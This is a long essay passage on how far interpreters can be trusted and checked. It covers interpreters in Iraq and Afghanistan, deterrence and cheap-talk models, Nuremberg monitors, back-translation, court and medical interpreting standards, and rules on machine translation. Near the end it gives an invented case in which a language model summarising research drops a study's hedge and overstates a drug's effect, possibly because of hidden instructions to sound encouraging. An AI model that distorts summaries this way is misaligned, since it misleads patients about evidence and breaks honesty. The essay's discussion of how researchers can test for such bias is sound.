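Insurgents in Iraq treated interpreters as traitors. ProPublica and the *Los Angeles Times* reported in 2009 that at least 360 interpreters working for one American contractor and its successor had died there between 2003 and 2008. Many others hid their work from neighbours and relatives. Interpreters often wore masks on patrol until the US military in Baghdad banned the masks in 2008, arguing that professional soldiers did not hide their faces. It allowed exceptions after protests.

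Iraqis who worked for the Americans also felt that their employers suspected them. In a 2007 *New Yorker* article, George Packer described embassy employees whose badges did not let them skip the queues outside the Green Zone, the fortified government district of Baghdad. Insurgents could watch them as they waited. The embassy had reason to fear infiltrators, but it treated people who were risking their lives to work for it as possible enemies.

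Threats could weaken or strengthen an interpreter's loyalty. If insurgents knew his family's address, they might force him to inform on a patrol. But once they had marked him for death, he had little to gain by changing sides, and his safety depended on the foreigners. Special immigrant visas also gave interpreters a reason to stay loyal, since applicants generally needed a period of faithful service and a supervisor's recommendation. Congress created these visas for Iraqi and Afghan interpreters in 2006 and later extended them to other employees.

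This was a strong reason to stay loyal, but it may also have encouraged an interpreter to please the supervisor, who could judge his courage and punctuality but seldom his translations. An interpreter who wanted a good letter might hesitate to tell a captain that he had insulted an elder. The dragomans of Pera had softened messages partly because they feared a vizier, and an Afghan interpreter could have reason to soften them for his own employer.

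### Resettlement in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the promise of resettlement was much less secure. The American programme for Iraqi employees had stopped taking new applications in 2014, though a small separate programme for translators remained. In January 2025 President Trump suspended refugee admissions, and a freeze on foreign aid stopped the government-funded flights that carried Afghans with special visas. A travel ban in June covered most Afghans but exempted holders of these visas.

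In November 2025 an Afghan who had served in a CIA-backed unit was charged with shooting two members of the National Guard in Washington, one of whom died. He had not come as an interpreter, but the State Department stopped issuing visas to anyone travelling on an Afghan passport. The main special visa programme for Afghans closed to new applicants on 31 December. The next day a wider travel ban took effect that no longer exempted special visas, so even Afghans who had completed years of checks could not count on getting in.

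Britain offered resettlement to some Afghan staff from 2013, at first only to those still employed in December 2012. It opened a broader scheme, the Afghan Relocations and Assistance Policy, in April 2021. On 1 July 2025 it closed the scheme to new applications but promised to decide those it already had. Two weeks later the public learned that in February 2022 a defence official had mistakenly sent out a spreadsheet with the details of nearly 19,000 applicants. The applicants had given their names and histories so that officials could check whether they had been loyal. The government had discovered the leak in 2023, obtained a court order to keep it secret, and quietly moved some of the people at risk to Britain.

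## Checking an interpreter with a second channel

An employer can vet an interpreter's past, but he needs a second channel to check whether the interpreter translated a particular message correctly. Even a seldom-used channel can discourage cheating, because the interpreter does not know which messages his employer will compare.

### When an alteration pays

Let G be what an interpreter would gain by changing a message, q the probability that his employer catches him, and L what he would lose if caught, such as his job or his freedom. His expected loss is qL, so changing the message benefits him on average when G is greater than qL.

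Suppose an interpreter could make 50 coins by changing a price, and would lose a post worth 1,000 coins if his employer found out. The alteration pays only if q is below 50/1,000, or 5%. An employer who checks one conversation in fifteen, and never misses an alteration, makes cheating a bad bet. If his checks miss half the alterations, he has to check more than one conversation in ten. (This assumes that the interpreter keeps the 50 coins even when caught. If he has to give them back, the threshold falls slightly, to 4.8%.)

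A second channel deters an interpreter only if he believes it might expose him. The secret Japanese speaker whom the Dutch wanted at Nagasaki might have overheard more than Moses did, but he could not have deterred the interpreters until they learned he existed. The employer must also be willing to punish. Rauch's warning reached Noirot, but Noirot sided with his interpreter, Boubou, and did not punish him.

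False accusations weaken deterrence too. If an employer wrongly blames an honest interpreter with probability f, the interpreter loses fL on average even when honest, and cheating raises that average loss by only (q − f)L. With q at 8% and f at 4%, the increase is 40 coins, less than the 50 the interpreter can make by cheating. An ambassador who blames his interpreter for every failed negotiation gives him less reason to be honest.

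An honest interpreter may also have a reason to soften a message if the listener punishes bad news. Suppose a vizier has a 30% chance of losing his temper at a threat and having the interpreter beaten, and the interpreter would pay 400 coins to avoid a beating. Softening the threat is then worth 120 coins to him on average. This amount replaces G, so his employer now needs a q above 12% to deter him.

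The ambassador could threaten a heavier punishment for softening, but an interpreter in danger from both sides may refuse the job, as Finch's dragomans refused to deliver his protest. Making the faithful version safer may work better. For example, the ambassador could have a signed letter handed to the vizier, so that the vizier knows whose words they are. A dragoman may also soften the vizier's replies. If the ambassador shouts at him whenever the vizier refuses a request, the dragoman will probably report fewer refusals.

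### Two interpreters and shared errors

Deterrence does nothing about honest mistakes, but a second interpreter may catch them. If each interpreter gets a statement wrong with probability p, and their errors have correlation r, the probability that both are wrong is

p² + r·p(1 − p).

The first term is the chance that two unrelated errors coincide. The second is the extra overlap that arises when the same statements trip up both interpreters. A correlation of 0 means that their errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they always err together. With p = 0.10, the results are:

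| Correlation r | Both wrong | Only one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.1% | 19.8% |
| 0 | 1% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 12.6% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

When the correlation between the two interpreters' errors is 0.3 rather than 0, they disagree less often and so look more reliable, but they are both wrong on the same statement nearly four times as often. If they make the same mistake whenever both are wrong, about 4.2% of the statements they agree on are wrong, compared with 1.2% at a correlation of 0.

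The formula assumes that both interpreters are equally good and that each statement is either right or wrong. In practice, they may get a statement wrong in different ways, and their disagreement warns the employer. He still needs a way to decide which of them to believe, if either.

Two interpreters are likely to make some of the same errors if they learned from the same person, as Juan Pérez de Arteaga learned Nahuatl from Malintzin, or if they fear the same official. Two language models trained on much the same text may also share errors.

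The calculation fails if the two interpreters collude, because they can agree to give the same false translation. An employer can make collusion harder by keeping them apart, as in 1594, when de Nores apparently did not know that Alberti had already translated the sultan's letter. The employer can also offer a reward for reporting an alteration. If the first interpreter promises the second interpreter half of his 50 coins to keep quiet, a reward of more than 25 makes reporting him more profitable. However, the reward also gives the second interpreter a reason to invent an alteration.

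### How a biased interpreter can help

Economists have found conditions in which an interpreter's own interests, so far described only as a danger, can help. Their work starts from a model of two people who talk directly but want different things. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a sender who knows something a receiver needs to know before acting. Messages in this model are cheap talk, meaning that the sender gives up nothing by sending them and the receiver cannot verify them.

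Suppose a frontier commander knows how many soldiers he needs, and any number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The king wants to send exactly that number, but the commander always wants 20 more. If the king believed exact figures, the commander would add 20 to every request, so the king stops believing them.

The king can still believe a vague report. The commander says either "10 or fewer" or "more than 10", and the king sends the middle of the reported range, 5 soldiers or 55. If the commander needs exactly 10, he would like 30, which is halfway between 5 and 55, so he does not care which report he makes. If he needs fewer than 10 he prefers 5, and if he needs more he prefers 55, so he has no reason to lie.

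Sobel and Crawford proved that in equilibrium the sender always reveals only which range the truth lies in. Under further assumptions, the receiver does better as the two sides' interests become more similar. If the commander wanted only 10 extra soldiers, the dividing line would move from 10 to 30, and the king would learn more. A laboratory test, *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, found that people passed on less information when their interests diverged, but told more of the truth than the theory predicts.

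A messenger who makes random changes can let more information through. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, worked out the best rules for a neutral mediator. For the king and the commander, one such rule works like this:

1. The commander tells the messenger "20 or fewer" or "more than 20".
2. The messenger always delivers "20 or fewer" correctly, but changes "more than 20" to "20 or fewer" one time in sixteen.
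3. The king knows the rule. When he hears "20 or fewer", he sends 20 soldiers, allowing for the larger requests that the messenger has changed. Otherwise he sends 60.

A commander who needs 15 soldiers would like 35. In direct talk he would say "more than 10", because the king would then send 55 instead of 5, and 55 is closer to 35. With the messenger, he admits that he needs 20 or fewer, because the king would then send 20 instead of 60, and 20 is closer to 35. The messenger's random changes occasionally mislead the king, but they make the commander more honest. The king's typical error (the root mean square) falls from about 25 soldiers to 23. It would be 29 if he heard nothing.

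The improvement is small and depends on how far the two sides disagree. Goltsman and colleagues show that no mediator can help if the sender's bias is more than half the range (here, more than 50 soldiers). If the bias is no more than an eighth of the range, the two sides can do just as well without a mediator by talking in two rounds.

This messenger has no interests of his own, but *Communication via a strategic mediator* (Ivanov, 2010) shows that for any difference between the parties' preferences, there is a self-interested mediator who helps the receiver just as much. *A strategic mediator who is biased in the same direction* (Mechtenberg and Münster, 2012) explains that this mediator must be biased by a particular amount in the opposite direction from the sender, so the messenger would have to want the king to send too few soldiers. A messenger who wants exactly what the king wants,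 or who leans the commander's way but less strongly, cannot improve on direct talk.

Mechtenberg and Münster also found an exception: in an example with four possible facts, a mediator who was biased in the same direction as the sender, but more strongly, could help. He helped only if the others were unsure whether he was biased, and if the sender could already convey something by talking directly.

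Who gains from a mediator depends on the model. In Goltsman and colleagues' setting, the best neutral mediator benefits both sides on average. In *Mediated Persuasion* (Kosenko, 2020), the sender never benefits, while the receiver can gain from a mediator who wants to reveal more than the sender does but not everything. In *Hierarchical cheap talk*, Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada (2013) studied chains of self-interested intermediaries, which resemble relay interpreting. If nobody in the chain randomises, adding intermediaries cannot get more information through, and their order makes no difference. Either result can fail when people do randomise.

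These models give some support to Liston's view that a pliable dragoman could be useful. A vizier who knows that an ambassador exaggerates will discount his threats, and a dragoman who tends to soften them might make the message more believable. But the vizier would need to know roughly how much the dragoman softened, and dragomans whose fear varied from day to day were not that predictable. The models also measure success by the quality of the receiver's decision, while Liston wanted the vizier to give way. And they compare a mediator with direct talk, which was impossible without a common language.

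### Other routes to the Porte

British ambassadors in Istanbul had several ways to check or bypass their dragomans. Berridge finds that ambassadors rarely depended on them completely. Some used an embassy doctor in sensitive business. Others had colleagues who knew enough Turkish to do some of a dragoman's work, such as Paul Rycaut, the embassy's secretary, or Dudley North, its treasurer. David Morier, a secretary in the early nineteenth century, had been born in Smyrna and educated at Harrow.

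An ambassador could also speak with the Porte's own chief dragoman, if they shared a language. During Liston's first posting, in 1794–95, the two had Greek and Hebrew in common. This replaced the embassy's dragoman with one employed by the vizier. The chief dragoman's account was most useful for comparison with the embassy dragoman's, because the two men worked for opposite sides and were less likely to make the same changes.

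These routes mattered most when Ottoman officials distrusted the embassy's dragomans. In its 1819 complaint to the foreign secretary, the Levant Company proposed one for the Porte's benefit. Whenever the government sent the ambassador new instructions, it would also give the Turkish resident in London a note with much the same content. If the dragoman in Istanbul then delivered a weak version, the vizier could compare it with the resident's report. But the resident might soften the note too, since he also had to report bad news to the vizier.

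Written messages were easier to check because the employer could have them translated again at home. Venice needed about a month to get its second translation of the sultan's letter in 1594, which was too slow for an urgent reply. But even a late check could deter a dragoman who expected to keep his job for decades. Checking worked only if the original was sent with the translation, and Barton prevented this by keeping the sultan's letter.

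### Monitors at Nuremberg

Speech was much harder to check, especially once interpreters began to translate while the speaker was still talking. The first major international event to use this method was the trial of leading Nazis at Nuremberg in 1945–46, which took place in English, French, German and Russian. Gaiba reports in *Interpretation at the Nuremberg Trial* that André Kaminker, the chief French interpreter, thought the method unsuitable for a trial. With this method, speakers no longer paused for the interpreter, so they could not listen to the translation and correct it. The judges could not do all the checking either, because none of them knew all their colleagues' languages, according to *The Nuremberg Trials*.

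The court therefore had monitors, who listened for mistakes during the proceedings. If an interpreter was struggling, the monitor could ask for a break and replace him. Each team had twelve interpreters, three for each language. At the Russian desk, for example, one translated from English, one from French and one from German, so no message had to go through a third language. Teams rotated every ninety minutes.

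The monitor could also signal the speaker with lights. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Translation in the Courtroom* describes a yellow light that meant "slow down" and a red one that meant "stop and repeat." The trial could go no faster than sixty words a minute. Judges were therefore more likely to hear a correction before they relied on a mistake, whereas a second translation of a letter might arrive after the reply had been sent.

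The lights did not always help. One defendant, Hans Fritzsche, recalled German speakers who saw the yellow light and politely paused in the middle of a sentence, while the interpreter was still waiting for the verb. He wrote that parts of some German arguments were "entirely lost in translation". Fritzsche had an interest in saying that the court had missed the defence's arguments, but the problem he describes is real, because the verb often comes at the end of a German sentence.

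Monitors also did not prevent every deliberate alteration. Two people who worked at the trial remembered interpreters who refused to repeat witnesses' filthy language and gave a cleaner version. Nobody can measure how often this happened. Gaiba explains that the original speeches survive on sound recordings, but the exact translations the court heard do not. Editors tidied the official transcripts. A recording is a good second channel only if it preserves both the speaker's words and the interpreter's.

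Hermann Göring, the most senior surviving Nazi leader on trial, checked the translation himself. He understood English, so he heard the American prosecutor, Robert Jackson, and then the German version. When Jackson produced a document as evidence that Germany had planned in 1935 to free the Rhineland, Göring objected that *Freimachung des Rheins* meant clearing the river Rhine. Jackson had to withdraw the document. The translator had written "liberation of the Rhine", and Jackson or his staff had changed "Rhine" to "Rhineland".

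Göring had a strong reason to look for mistakes, but he also used complaints as a tactic. Sometimes he called a translation inaudible or inadequate, which forced Jackson to rephrase a long question. At other times he called it inadequate and then answered anyway. Jackson complained that Göring used the time to prepare his replies. An opponent who knows both languages may notice errors that a monitor misses, but someone neutral has to judge his objections.

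### Back-translation

Göring also objected to the way the court quoted German documents. Translators had put them into English for the prosecutors. When Jackson read from the English, an interpreter without the original translated it back into German. Göring had the original, and he complained that the interpreter was using "many strong expressions" that were not in it.

The court had produced a back-translation by accident. Someone who wants to check a translation can produce one on purpose by asking a second translator who has not seen the original to put the text back into the first language. The checker can then compare the result with the original without knowing the other language. But as at Nuremberg, a difference shows only that the wording changed on the round trip, and either translator may have changed it.

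More seriously, a back-translation can match the original even when the translation is bad. Suppose the King's letter asks for his "prisoners", and the Prince's language has one word for both prisoners and slaves. The back-translator guesses from a date and a threat that the letter is about prisoners, and writes "prisoners". The King is satisfied, but the Prince still thinks they are discussing slaves. A skilled back-translator may be worse here than a clumsy one, because he is better at working out what the original meant.

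Back-translation also misses literal translations that mislead. "We will bury you" goes back into Russian as exactly what Khrushchev said. Back-translation is better at finding omissions and wrong numbers than at showing how a reader will understand a phrase. To find that out, the King would have to ask someone at the Prince's court to explain the letter's demands in his own words.

A back-translation might have been useful at Waitangi. A person who had not seen Hobson's draft would probably have translated *kawanatanga* as "government", as Kawharu later did, and Hobson could then have asked why "sovereignty" was missing. A missionary who already knew what Hobson wanted might have written "sovereignty" and hidden the difference. But Hobson would have had to postpone the meeting with the chiefs to make a proper check.

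### Witkoff and the Kremlin's interpreters

At a diplomatic meeting, the usual safeguard is for each side to bring its own interpreter, who can listen to the other. Because the interpreters work for opponents, they have little reason to collude and are unlikely to be biased in the same direction. Lu's *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games* (2017) offers some theoretical support. It finds that a decision-maker does well to consult several informed people with small and opposite biases, though he still does not learn everything.

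In May 2025, NBC News' *Trump envoy relied on Kremlin interpreter in meetings with Putin* reported that Steve Witkoff had done without this safeguard. Witkoff, President Trump's envoy, was negotiating an end to the war in Ukraine and does not speak Russian. He used the Kremlin's interpreters when he met President Vladimir Putin in Moscow on 11 February and 13 March and in St Petersburg on 11 April. Fenbert (2025), in *Witkoff uses Kremlin translators in meetings with Putin, NBC reports*, notes that the story came from one American and two Western officials, whom NBC News did not name. The New Times' *At the negotiations in Moscow, the interpreter for Trump's special envoy* (2025) claimed that the interpreter worked for the Russian Foreign Ministry and the state broadcaster RT.

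Michael McFaul, a former American ambassador to Russia, told NBC News that this was "a very bad idea". One of the Western officials pointed out that if Putin and the interpreters spoke to each other in Russian, Witkoff would not understand them. He could have missed useful information even if the interpreters correctly translated everything said to him.

None of these reports identifies a mistranslation. Putin also had a reason to want accurate interpreting, since he could hardly get the terms he wanted if Witkoff misunderstood them. But he would have had no such reason where a vague or friendlier version suited him better. In the deterrence condition, q was close to zero because Witkoff could not catch an alteration himself. L was probably small too, since a Kremlin interpreter had little to fear from the Americans and no reason to expect the Kremlin to punish a change that helped it.

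Witkoff also lacked an independent account of what Putin had said in Russian. If the two governments later disagreed about a promise, he could offer only his memory of the Kremlin interpreter's English. The Kremlin published a short video of a meeting, but the talks lasted for hours. An American interpreter could have solved much of this problem by sitting beside Witkoff and taking notes, even if the Kremlin's interpreter did all the interpreting.

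## Codes, certification and liability for court and medical interpreters

Witkoff could have brought an American interpreter to Moscow, but a defendant or a hospital patient usually has to accept whoever the court or hospital provides, if it provides anyone. Professional codes, examinations and the threat of lawsuits are supposed to make these interpreters reliable even when nobody in the room can check their work.

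### What the codes require

Under the U.S. Courts' *Standards for Performance and Professional Responsibility for Contract Court Interpreters*, an interpreter becomes an officer of the court when she takes her oath. She has to interpret everything, without additions, omissions or explanations, and preserve the speaker's level of language. She also has to correct any mistakes she discovers in her own work, be impartial, keep confidences and disclose conflicts of interest, such as earlier work for one of the parties. In 1563, Philip II similarly made interpreters in his American courts swear to conceal nothing and add nothing.

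Medical codes include most of these duties but give the interpreter more to do when a patient misunderstands. In an invented case, a doctor tells a man that his tuberculosis test was positive. The man smiles and says, "Thank God." The doctor assumes he is relieved to have an explanation for his cough and moves on. The interpreter has translated both correctly, but she can see that the man thinks "positive" means good news.

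NCIHC's *National Standards of Practice for Interpreters* (2005), a code for American medical interpreters, says they should alert everyone involved to a significant cultural misunderstanding. It includes medicine among the cultures they should know. In its example, a doctor asks a patient who is fasting for religious reasons to take a pill, and the interpreter may point out the conflict.

Suppose the same man later appears as a witness. A lawyer asks whether his test was positive, and he answers, "Yes, thank God."

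| Problem | Federal court standards | NCIHC medical standards |
|---|---|---|
| The words "Thank God" | Interpret them exactly | Interpret them exactly |
| The misunderstanding | Do not explain it | Point it out to both doctor and patient |
| A danger to the man's health | Give no advice or opinion | May speak up to prevent serious harm |

A witness's answer in court is evidence, and the two sides may want the jury to draw different conclusions from it. An interpreter who explained what the witness meant would be giving evidence herself, and nobody could cross-examine her. In a clinic, the doctor and patient both want the patient to understand the test result.

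### The conduit and the advocate

Supporters of the strict rule describe the interpreter as a conduit who passes on what each person says and otherwise stays out of the conversation. NAJIT's *On Protocols and Professional Standards*, from an association of court interpreters, argues that every one of the courts' rules protects the constitutional rights of defendants who do not speak English. An interpreter who explains can also be wrong, since the man with tuberculosis may thank God for bad news as well as good.

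The opposing view is that an interpreter who sees a misunderstanding and says nothing has failed at her job, even if her words are accurate. CHIA (2018), a set of standards for medical interpreters in California, also gives her the roles of clarifying messages, clarifying cultural ideas and advocating for the patient. Advocacy is the most contested of these, because an interpreter who takes the patient's side is no longer impartial. According to a Commonwealth Fund summary, the NCIHC standards allow advocacy only to prevent harm. NCIHC later published the paper *Interpreter Advocacy in Healthcare Encounters* (2021).

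Whether the interpreter intervenes openly seems to matter most. In a draft revision of its code, NCIHC asks interpreters to make clear when they are speaking for themselves and to tell everyone what was said in any side conversation. The interpreter who privately told a Deaf patient not to book surgery would have broken this rule even if her advice was good, because the doctor never heard it.

The conduit view is strongest for testimony and weaker when a judge is explaining a guilty plea to a defendant who nods without understanding. The defendant isn't giving evidence then, and he could go to prison because of his confusion. An interpreter could tell the judge about the possible misunderstanding without commenting on the case.

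### Negron's murder trial

In 1967 a court in Suffolk County, New York, tried Rogelio Negron, a farm worker from Puerto Rico, for stabbing a housemate to death in a drunken quarrel. Negron spoke no English, and his lawyer spoke no Spanish. Twelve of the state's fourteen witnesses testified in English. The prosecution had hired an interpreter to translate the Spanish testimony into English, and she went home when she wasn't needed for that. During two short breaks in the four-day trial, she summarised for Negron what the English-speaking witnesses had said. The jury convicted him, and the court sentenced him to twenty years to life.

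One of those witnesses, an investigator who also spoke Spanish, testified that Negron had admitted killing the man over an insult. Negron denied saying this. He claimed the other man had pulled the knife and died by accident in the struggle.

In *United States of America Ex Rel. Rogelio Nieves Negron v. New York* (1970), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Negron's trial had been unfair. The judges did not know whether the summaries of testimony given to him were accurate, because no record of them existed. But even perfect summaries would have come too late for him to suggest questions while a witness was still testifying. The state argued that Negron had given up his right to an interpreter by not asking for one. He had told a lower court, "I did not know that they were supposed to tell me." The appeals court ruled that a judge who knows a defendant has severe difficulty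 with English must tell him that he has a right to a competent interpreter, at public expense if necessary.

The introduction to *U.S. ex rel. Negrón v. New York*, an edited version of the opinion, credits the decision with inspiring the U.S. Congress's *Court Interpreters Act* (1978). Congress told the administrative office of the federal courts to set qualifications for interpreters and certify those who met them. The Act covers only cases the United States government brings, so it would not have helped Negron, whom New York prosecuted. But it does address the argument the state used against him. Under the current law, the U.S. Code's *Interpreters in courts of the United States*, a defendant can give up an interpreter only by saying so on the record, after the judge has explained the consequences through an interpreter.

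### What the federal examination tests

The federal courts currently examine interpreters only in Spanish. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Examinee Handbook* (2024), candidates first take a multiple-choice test, on which they need 75% in each language, and then a five-part oral examination, on which they need 80%.

| Task | Length | Share of the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Read an English document aloud in Spanish | About 230 words | 10% |
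| Read a Spanish document aloud in English | About 230 words | 10% |
| Interpret a lawyer's speech to a jury while it is playing | About 840 words in 7 minutes | 30% |
| Interpret a lawyer's questions and a Spanish-speaking witness's answers, one at a time | About 900 words in 20 minutes | 35% |
| Interpret English testimony while it is playing | About 600 words, at up to 160 words a minute | 15% |

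Examiners listen to a recording of the candidate and score words and phrases that they chose in advance. More than a quarter of these test whether the candidate keeps details that are easy to lose, such as numbers, names, emphasis and swearing. The Nuremberg interpreters who cleaned up witnesses' language would have lost marks. However, candidates know they are being recorded, so the examination tests their skill and cannot show how honest they will be later.

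State courts run their own examinations, and the results suggest how few people reach this kind of standard. In New Jersey Courts' *Court Interpreter Oral Exam Statistics*, which covers 398 examinations between 2017 and 2023, only 6% earned the top grade and 18% the one below it. In the Judicial Council of California's *California Court Interpreter Workforce Study* (2025), the average pass rate was under 10%, compared with 21% for candidates who took a training course. The council calls the course effective, but it was for people who had nearly passed before, so they would probably have done better than average anyway.

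Difficult examinations leave some languages with hardly any certified interpreters. In California in 2023–24, interpreters with the proper credentials handled almost 99% of the Spanish work but only 28% of the Punjabi. Court managers there want a lower tier of certification for simple cases. An appeals judge and several educators defended the current standard as necessary for quality, but a Punjabi speaker benefits little from it if the court has to use someone who has not passed the examination.

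The supply of federal interpreters is also growing slowly. The courts certified more than 1,250 people between 1980 and 2020, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Examinee Handbook* (2020), and the 2024 edition gives a total of more than 1,360. In 2025 the office began offering both stages of the exam every year to certify more people, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Registration Open for the Federal Court Interpreter Certification Examination* (2025). The courts don't train interpreters, and U.S. Courts' *Federal Court Interpreter Certification Examination* tells candidates to find their own courses.

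### How an interpreter's politeness affects a witness

Some of the best evidence that tone matters in court comes from the linguist Susan Berk-Seligson, who observed interpreters in American courtrooms and published her findings in *The Bilingual Courtroom* (1990). She noticed that interpreters often added or dropped polite forms. To test whether this affected jurors, she recorded two versions of the same testimony by a Spanish-speaking witness. The interpreter kept the witness's politeness in one version, for example by translating *señor* as "sir", and left it out in the other.

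More than 500 mock jurors took part in her experiments. Those who heard the polite English rated the witness as more convincing, competent, intelligent and trustworthy than did those who heard the plainer version. The witness's Spanish was equally polite in both versions, so the interpreter caused the difference.

The listeners rated a witness from a recording. They did not weigh other evidence, argue with fellow jurors or reach a verdict, so the experiment cannot show how often a missing "sir" changes the result of a trial. But credibility can decide a case like Negron's, in which the jury had to choose between a defendant's account and an investigator's. An interpreter who made a rude witness sound courteous could also make that witness seem more credible.

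### Counting errors in children's clinics

For their first study of medical interpreting, published in 2003, the paediatrician Glenn Flores and his colleagues taped thirteen visits to a children's clinic by Spanish-speaking families and checked the interpreting afterwards. Hospital interpreters worked at six of the visits. At the other seven, whoever was available interpreted, such as a nurse, a social worker or, once, the patient's eleven-year-old sibling.

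The researchers found 396 errors, about 31 per visit, and judged that 63% of them could have affected the child's treatment. Just over half of the errors were omissions. Some interpreters left out questions about drug allergies, or instructions on how much of a medicine to give and how often. One told a mother to put an oral antibiotic in her child's ears. Of the errors by untrained interpreters, 77% were potentially harmful, but so were 53% of those by the hospital's own interpreters.

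The second study, in 2012, covered 57 visits to the two largest children's emergency departments in Massachusetts and found 1,884 errors.

| Who interpreted | Visits | Errors that could have affected treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Professional interpreter | 20 | 12% |
| Untrained interpreter | 27 | 22% |
| Nobody | 10 | 20% |

Using an untrained interpreter was therefore no better on this measure than using none, at least in this small sample. Among the professionals, training made a large difference, but years of experience did not. Interpreters with at least 100 hours of training made a median of 12 errors per visit, of which 2% were potentially harmful. Those with less training made a median of 33 errors, of which 12% were potentially harmful. Very roughly, that is one potentially harmful error every four visits for the more trained interpreters and four at each visit for the others.

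Flores and his colleagues concluded that requiring 100 hours of training might greatly reduce errors. This is plausible, but they did not assign interpreters to training at random, so those who completed a long course may already have been more careful or better at languages. The studies also measured errors that could have caused harm, but did not follow the children to find out which errors did.

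### One word in a Florida hospital

In January 1980 an ambulance brought eighteen-year-old Willie Ramirez to a Florida hospital in a coma. His family spoke mainly Spanish and told the staff that he was *intoxicado*. Cubans use this word for someone who is ill from something he has eaten or drunk, and the family suspected a bad meal. The doctors took it to mean "intoxicated" and treated him for a drug overdose. He was bleeding inside his skull, and by the time they discovered this, about two days later, he had lost the use of his arms and legs.

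The case passes the three tests better than *mokusatsu* does. The staff misunderstood the word, they relied on it, and a correct diagnosis on the first day might have allowed surgeons to limit the damage. Still, the word was probably not the only cause, because doctors can look for other explanations of a coma whatever the family tells them.

Nobody called a professional interpreter, apparently because both sides thought they understood each other. With no interpreter to blame, the claim fell on the hospital and the doctors. They reached a settlement reportedly worth about $71 million over Ramirez's lifetime. A settlement creates no legal precedent, but this one showed hospitals how expensive it could be to do without an interpreter.

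Most claims are far smaller. In *The High Costs of Language Barriers in Medical Malpractice* (2010), Kelvin Quan reviewed 1,373 claims against doctors and hospitals covered by one insurer and linked 35 of them to language problems. In 32 of the 35, the staff had not used a competent interpreter. The total does not include patients who never learned that a misunderstanding had harmed them.

### Who answers for a mistake

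A patient whose treatment goes wrong usually sues the doctor or the hospital, which had a duty to communicate with him and has insurance. He may also have a claim against the interpreter or the agency that sent her. The organisations that certify medical interpreters can withdraw a certificate, but most states let people interpret without one.

A defendant convicted after bad interpreting generally appeals rather than suing the interpreter, because he needs a new trial more than money. Federal law requires the judge to replace an interpreter who cannot communicate effectively, and courts can also stop hiring that interpreter. An interpreter who deliberately mistranslates under oath may be prosecuted, but the prosecutor has to prove what she knew and intended.

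Somebody has to notice an interpreter's mistake before anything can be done about it. An American court reporter normally writes down only the English. If a witness says "I pushed him" in Spanish and the interpreter says "I hit him", the transcript contains "I hit him", and an appeals court has nothing to compare it with. A second interpreter or another bilingual person in the room can catch the error at the time, and a sound recording can reveal it later. Under the U.S. Code, a party may ask a federal judge to order a recording, and the judge must consider the interpreter's qualifications and the length or complexity of the case.

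Bilingual jurors are supposed to rely on the official interpretation rather than their own understanding of the original testimony. In *Hernandez v. New York* (1991), a prosecutor had removed Latino candidates from a jury because he doubted that they would accept the official interpretation of Spanish testimony, and the Supreme Court allowed it. The rule ensures that all jurors consider the same evidence, but it can exclude the people most likely to notice an interpreting error.

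Hospitals have even less evidence to check, because most visits are not recorded. Without the tapes Flores and his colleagues made, the doctor would have had no reason to suspect that the mother had received the wrong instructions about the antibiotic.

### Rules on machine translation

American judges have mostly dealt with machine translation in cases where the police used it. In 2017 a Kansas state trooper used Google Translate to ask Omar Cruz-Zamora for permission to search his car, and found about fourteen pounds of cocaine and methamphetamine. The program had translated the trooper's question as "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", which is closer to "Can I look for the car?" The police car's camera had recorded the exchange, so interpreters could examine it later. In 2018 a federal judge ruled that Cruz-Zamora had not clearly consented, and excluded the drugs from evidence.

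Federal courts rely on people to interpret their own hearings. According to U.S. Courts' *Interpreter Categories*, they choose a certified interpreter if one is reasonably available, and otherwise use someone less qualified. Interpreters must also swear to translate truly, which software cannot do. But courts can save money by using an uncertified interpreter, who costs $382 a day from October 2026, compared with $617 for a certified one, according to U.S. Courts' *Federal Court Interpreters*.

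Health care has a more specific rule. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. Under regulations that the Department of Health and Human Services issued in 2024, a qualified human translator must review a machine translation in any of three situations:

- the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care
- accuracy is essential
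- the original contains complex, technical or non-literal language

Discharge instructions would normally need a review, but a parking notice might not. For conversation, the regulations require a qualified interpreter who follows accepted professional ethics, including confidentiality. They also generally bar hospitals from using a child to interpret, except temporarily in an emergency.

Federal policy has since moved away from language services. In March 2025 President Trump made English the official language and revoked a 2000 order directing agencies to improve access for people with limited English. That July, the Justice Department issued guidance encouraging agencies to consider AI translation. Neither step amended the human-review rule. In October 2025 a federal court struck down other parts of the 2024 regulations, those concerning gender identity. The rule may still protect patients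 less than it seems to, because a hospital that skips the review is unlikely to face a penalty unless someone complains or federal officials investigate.

The European Union's 2010 directive on criminal proceedings entitles suspects to interpreting, and to written translations of essential documents, that are good enough for a fair trial. It does not mention machine translation, so it neither bans the use of software nor requires a human to check the output. Suspects can complain if the quality is too poor, whether a person or software produced the translation, but a suspect who cannot read the original may not know that anything is wrong.

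## AI systems that translate and summarize

Outside courts and hospitals too, many people now get translations and summaries from a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text. As with a dragoman, it matters whether the model alters messages in a consistent direction and whether the user can tell.

### Chance, training and instructions

In an invented example, a clinic's website uses a language model to summarise research for patients. One study concludes that a drug "may have reduced pain in some of the patients", but the model's summary reads, "The drug reduces pain."

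This could have happened by chance, because a model usually picks each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If the clinic ran the same request again, the output might include the "may". *Not too long do read* (2025), an evaluation of very short science summaries, found extreme variation in their length.

The model may also have acquired a tendency in training to drop the "may", in which case it would do so on most runs and with most studies. Or the developer or the clinic that deployed the model may have told it to sound encouraging. Patients normally don't see such instructions.

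The patient reads the same sentence in all three cases and cannot tell from it which one applies, just as a historian cannot tell from a softened letter why the translator softened it. But a researcher can test the AI system by repeating the request a hundred times, changing the study, or removing the clinic's instructions to see whether the output changes, which nobody could do with Mustafa, the sultan's translator.

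Training is harder to separate from instruction when the developer shapes the model's behaviour in post-training, a later stage of training. *We're Cooked!* (Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov, 2026) cites a study by Bladon and Bent that traces much of the geopolitical bias in language models to this stage. The developer may have intended such a bias, or it may be a side effect of something else the developer wanted.

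### A message passed along a hundred times

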